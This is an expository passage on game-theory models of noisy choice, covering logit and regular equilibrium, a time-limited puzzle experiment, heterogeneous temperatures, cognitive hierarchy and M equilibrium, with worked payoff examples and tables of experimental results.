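- An action with a higher expected utility has a higher probability.

In a matching pennies game, suppose Row gets 9 for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. Column gets −1 when Row gets 9 or 1, and 1 otherwise. Up is better for Row whenever Column plays Left more than one sixth of the time, and Right is better for Column whenever Row plays Up more than half the time. The last condition then requires Row to play Up with probability at least one half and Column to play Left with probability between one sixth and one half. These limits exclude five sixths of all possible pairs of probabilities.

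The conditions also imply the own-payoff effect, in which Row plays Up more often when Row's top prize rises. If Row did not, Column would play Left at least as often as before. Up would then be worth more to Row, so Row would have to play it more often, which is a contradiction.

Errors produce a regular equilibrium if exchanging them among the actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If one action has much noisier errors than the others, a worse action can be more likely to be chosen than a better one. Goeree and colleagues give an example with normal errors and actions worth 1, 2 and 3, where the first action's error has a variance of 10 and the others' a variance of 0.01. The first action should be chosen about 26% of the time (they say approximately half), and the second almost never. They know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

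Logit equilibrium with one temperature for both players is much easier to refute than regular equilibrium, because varying the temperature traces out only one or a few curves among the possible combinations of probabilities. With a separate temperature for each player, the remedy that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed, logit equilibrium becomes as permissive as regular equilibrium in a game like the one above, because it can reach every point strictly inside the sixth of the combinations that regular equilibrium allows. For example, Row plays Up 60% of the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time if Row's temperature is 0.99 and Column's is 0.29.

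Even with a single temperature, logit equilibrium rules out little in some games. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player, one of them so poor that logit equilibrium gives it almost no probability once 1/T exceeds a certain value. The other two actions can then share the probability in almost any proportion that gives the better one at least half. So when players avoid the poor action, an experimenter has one free parameter, T, with which to fit the one remaining proportion.

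Comparing games gives stronger tests. An experimenter can change the payoffs and observe play before and after. For each action, the experimenter subtracts the average expected utility of the player's actions from that action's expected utility, then ranks the actions by how much this difference rose, largest rise first. Haile and colleagues show that if the distribution of errors has not changed, the probability of the first action cannot have fallen, nor can the total probability of the first two, the first three and so on. The experimenter can calculate the expected utilities from the observed frequencies, without solving for an equilibrium or choosing a form for the errors.

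The assumption that the errors stay the same is weak, because the evidence on stakes suggests that people's errors grow with their payoffs. A failure might therefore mean only that the errors had changed.

### Puzzles under time pressure

Experiments with games test both how precisely people choose and whether they predict one another. An experiment on single decisions can test precision alone. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave 30 people puzzles in which they had to set three circles to black or white, with only one of the eight combinations correct. The participants first practised four puzzles, with ten seconds for each attempt. In the 285 test trials they had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance which. The test also included a fifth puzzle they hadn't practised.

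Ortega and Stocker fitted softmax with a reference distribution, which they set to each person's overall frequency of each answer. They gave each person a set of utilities for each puzzle and a temperature for each time limit. The model has 37 free parameters per person to fit 105 observed frequencies, so it cannot match them all automatically. Its main restriction is that extra time changes the temperature but not the utilities.

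The estimated 1/T rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time allowed. Each doubling of the time therefore multiplied the odds of choosing a better answer over a worse one by about the same factor. With less time, people relied more on default answers, mainly the solution that was correct most often and the all-black or all-white patterns.

The average KL divergence between observed and fitted choices was 0.024 for the model with a default, compared with 0.035 for plain softmax. Under plain softmax, choices become more even as time runs short, but the participants' choices moved towards their habits. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in the default, because Ortega and Stocker measured the fit on the same choices they used to estimate the model.

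A simpler process could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that in each trial a person either solves the puzzle in time or gives a habitual answer, and solves it more often when there is more time. With more time, the average choices would still move from habit to the correct answer, but all the wrong answers would become rarer by the same factor. Ortega and Stocker found that when the most common default answer was wrong, people avoided that answer in particular, which fits their model better.

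The fifth puzzle was the one people had practised most often, with its colours reversed, but they did not transfer what they had learned to it. Its estimated utilities were fairly flat and differed between people. The utilities in this experiment therefore describe what people had learned to recognise, not which answers were correct, so a person can choose precisely according to them and still often be wrong.

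### Different temperatures and mistaken beliefs

Even if everyone in a group is a thermaliser, the group's average choices need not follow softmax. Suppose half the people have T = 0.1 and half have T = 1, and all choose among actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0. On average, the group chooses these actions 67%, 25% and 8% of the time. The odds between the first two fit softmax with T = 0.2, but that would give the worthless action only 0.5%. The group also appears to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing the second action lowers the odds of choosing the first over the third from 8.0 to 6.4, although no individual's odds change.

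*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) builds equilibrium models in which players have different softmax temperatures, and compares them with cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people misjudge one another. In a cognitive hierarchy, players at level 0 choose at random. Players at each higher level choose the best reply to a mixture of the levels below, assuming that nobody else thinks as far ahead as they do. The paper shows that this theory is a limit of a softmax model in which temperatures differ and players overlook anyone with a lower temperature than their own.

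They tested the models on 74 students, who played 17 games once each. The models fitted about equally well in most of the games, but two games separated them clearly. In the first, a player earned the following points:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 |
| B | 91 | 27 | 51 |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 |

The students chose C 63% of the time, close to the 64% that logit equilibrium predicts. Both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium, but the step-by-step reasoning assumed by the cognitive hierarchy model never reaches it. The best reply to random play is B, the best reply to B is A, and the best reply to A is B again. The model's best fit was an even choice among the three actions.

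The second game was matching pennies, with Down listed twice for Row and Right listed twice for Column. Row got 50 points if the players chose Up and Left, 20 if they chose Down and Right, and 10 otherwise. Column got 10 points for either of those matches and 20 for a mismatch.

| | Observed | Logit equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Up | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Column chooses Left | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

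Logit equilibrium errs partly because it gives the duplicated actions too much probability, which is the red-bus problem. If we merge the duplicates and keep the same temperature, Row's predicted probability of Up rises to 0.73, close to how often the students chose it. Column's predicted probability of Left rises only to 0.37, so duplicates do not explain Column's choices.

Column's choices are a problem for any regular equilibrium. With Row choosing Up 78% of the time, Left earned Column an average of 12.2 points and Right earned 17.8, yet 71% of Column's choices were Left. These choices make sense if many players in Column's position expected Row to choose at random, because Left would then have earned an average of 16.7 points and Right 13.3. Unlike the players in Ochs's experiment, these students played the game only once, so they had no chance to correct such a belief.

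The fitted temperature also differs between the two games, although the same students played both. It is about 0.95 points for the game with A, B and C and 8.3 points for matching pennies. The higher figure probably partly reflects mistaken beliefs, because a model that assumes correct beliefs can treat a player's wrong prediction only as noise.

M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, relaxes both assumptions and has no temperature to estimate. It requires players to choose an action more often the better they believe it to be. They may misjudge how much better one action is than another, but they must rank the actions correctly. M equilibrium therefore predicts regions rather than points. In the matching pennies game that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey analysed, the region is the same sixth that regular equilibrium allows.

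M equilibrium still cannot explain Column's choices of Left in the game with duplicates. Right was better for Column, so Column would have chosen it more often if its beliefs had ranked the actions correctly. The cognitive hierarchy model can explain the choices of Left because its players can be wrong about which action is better.
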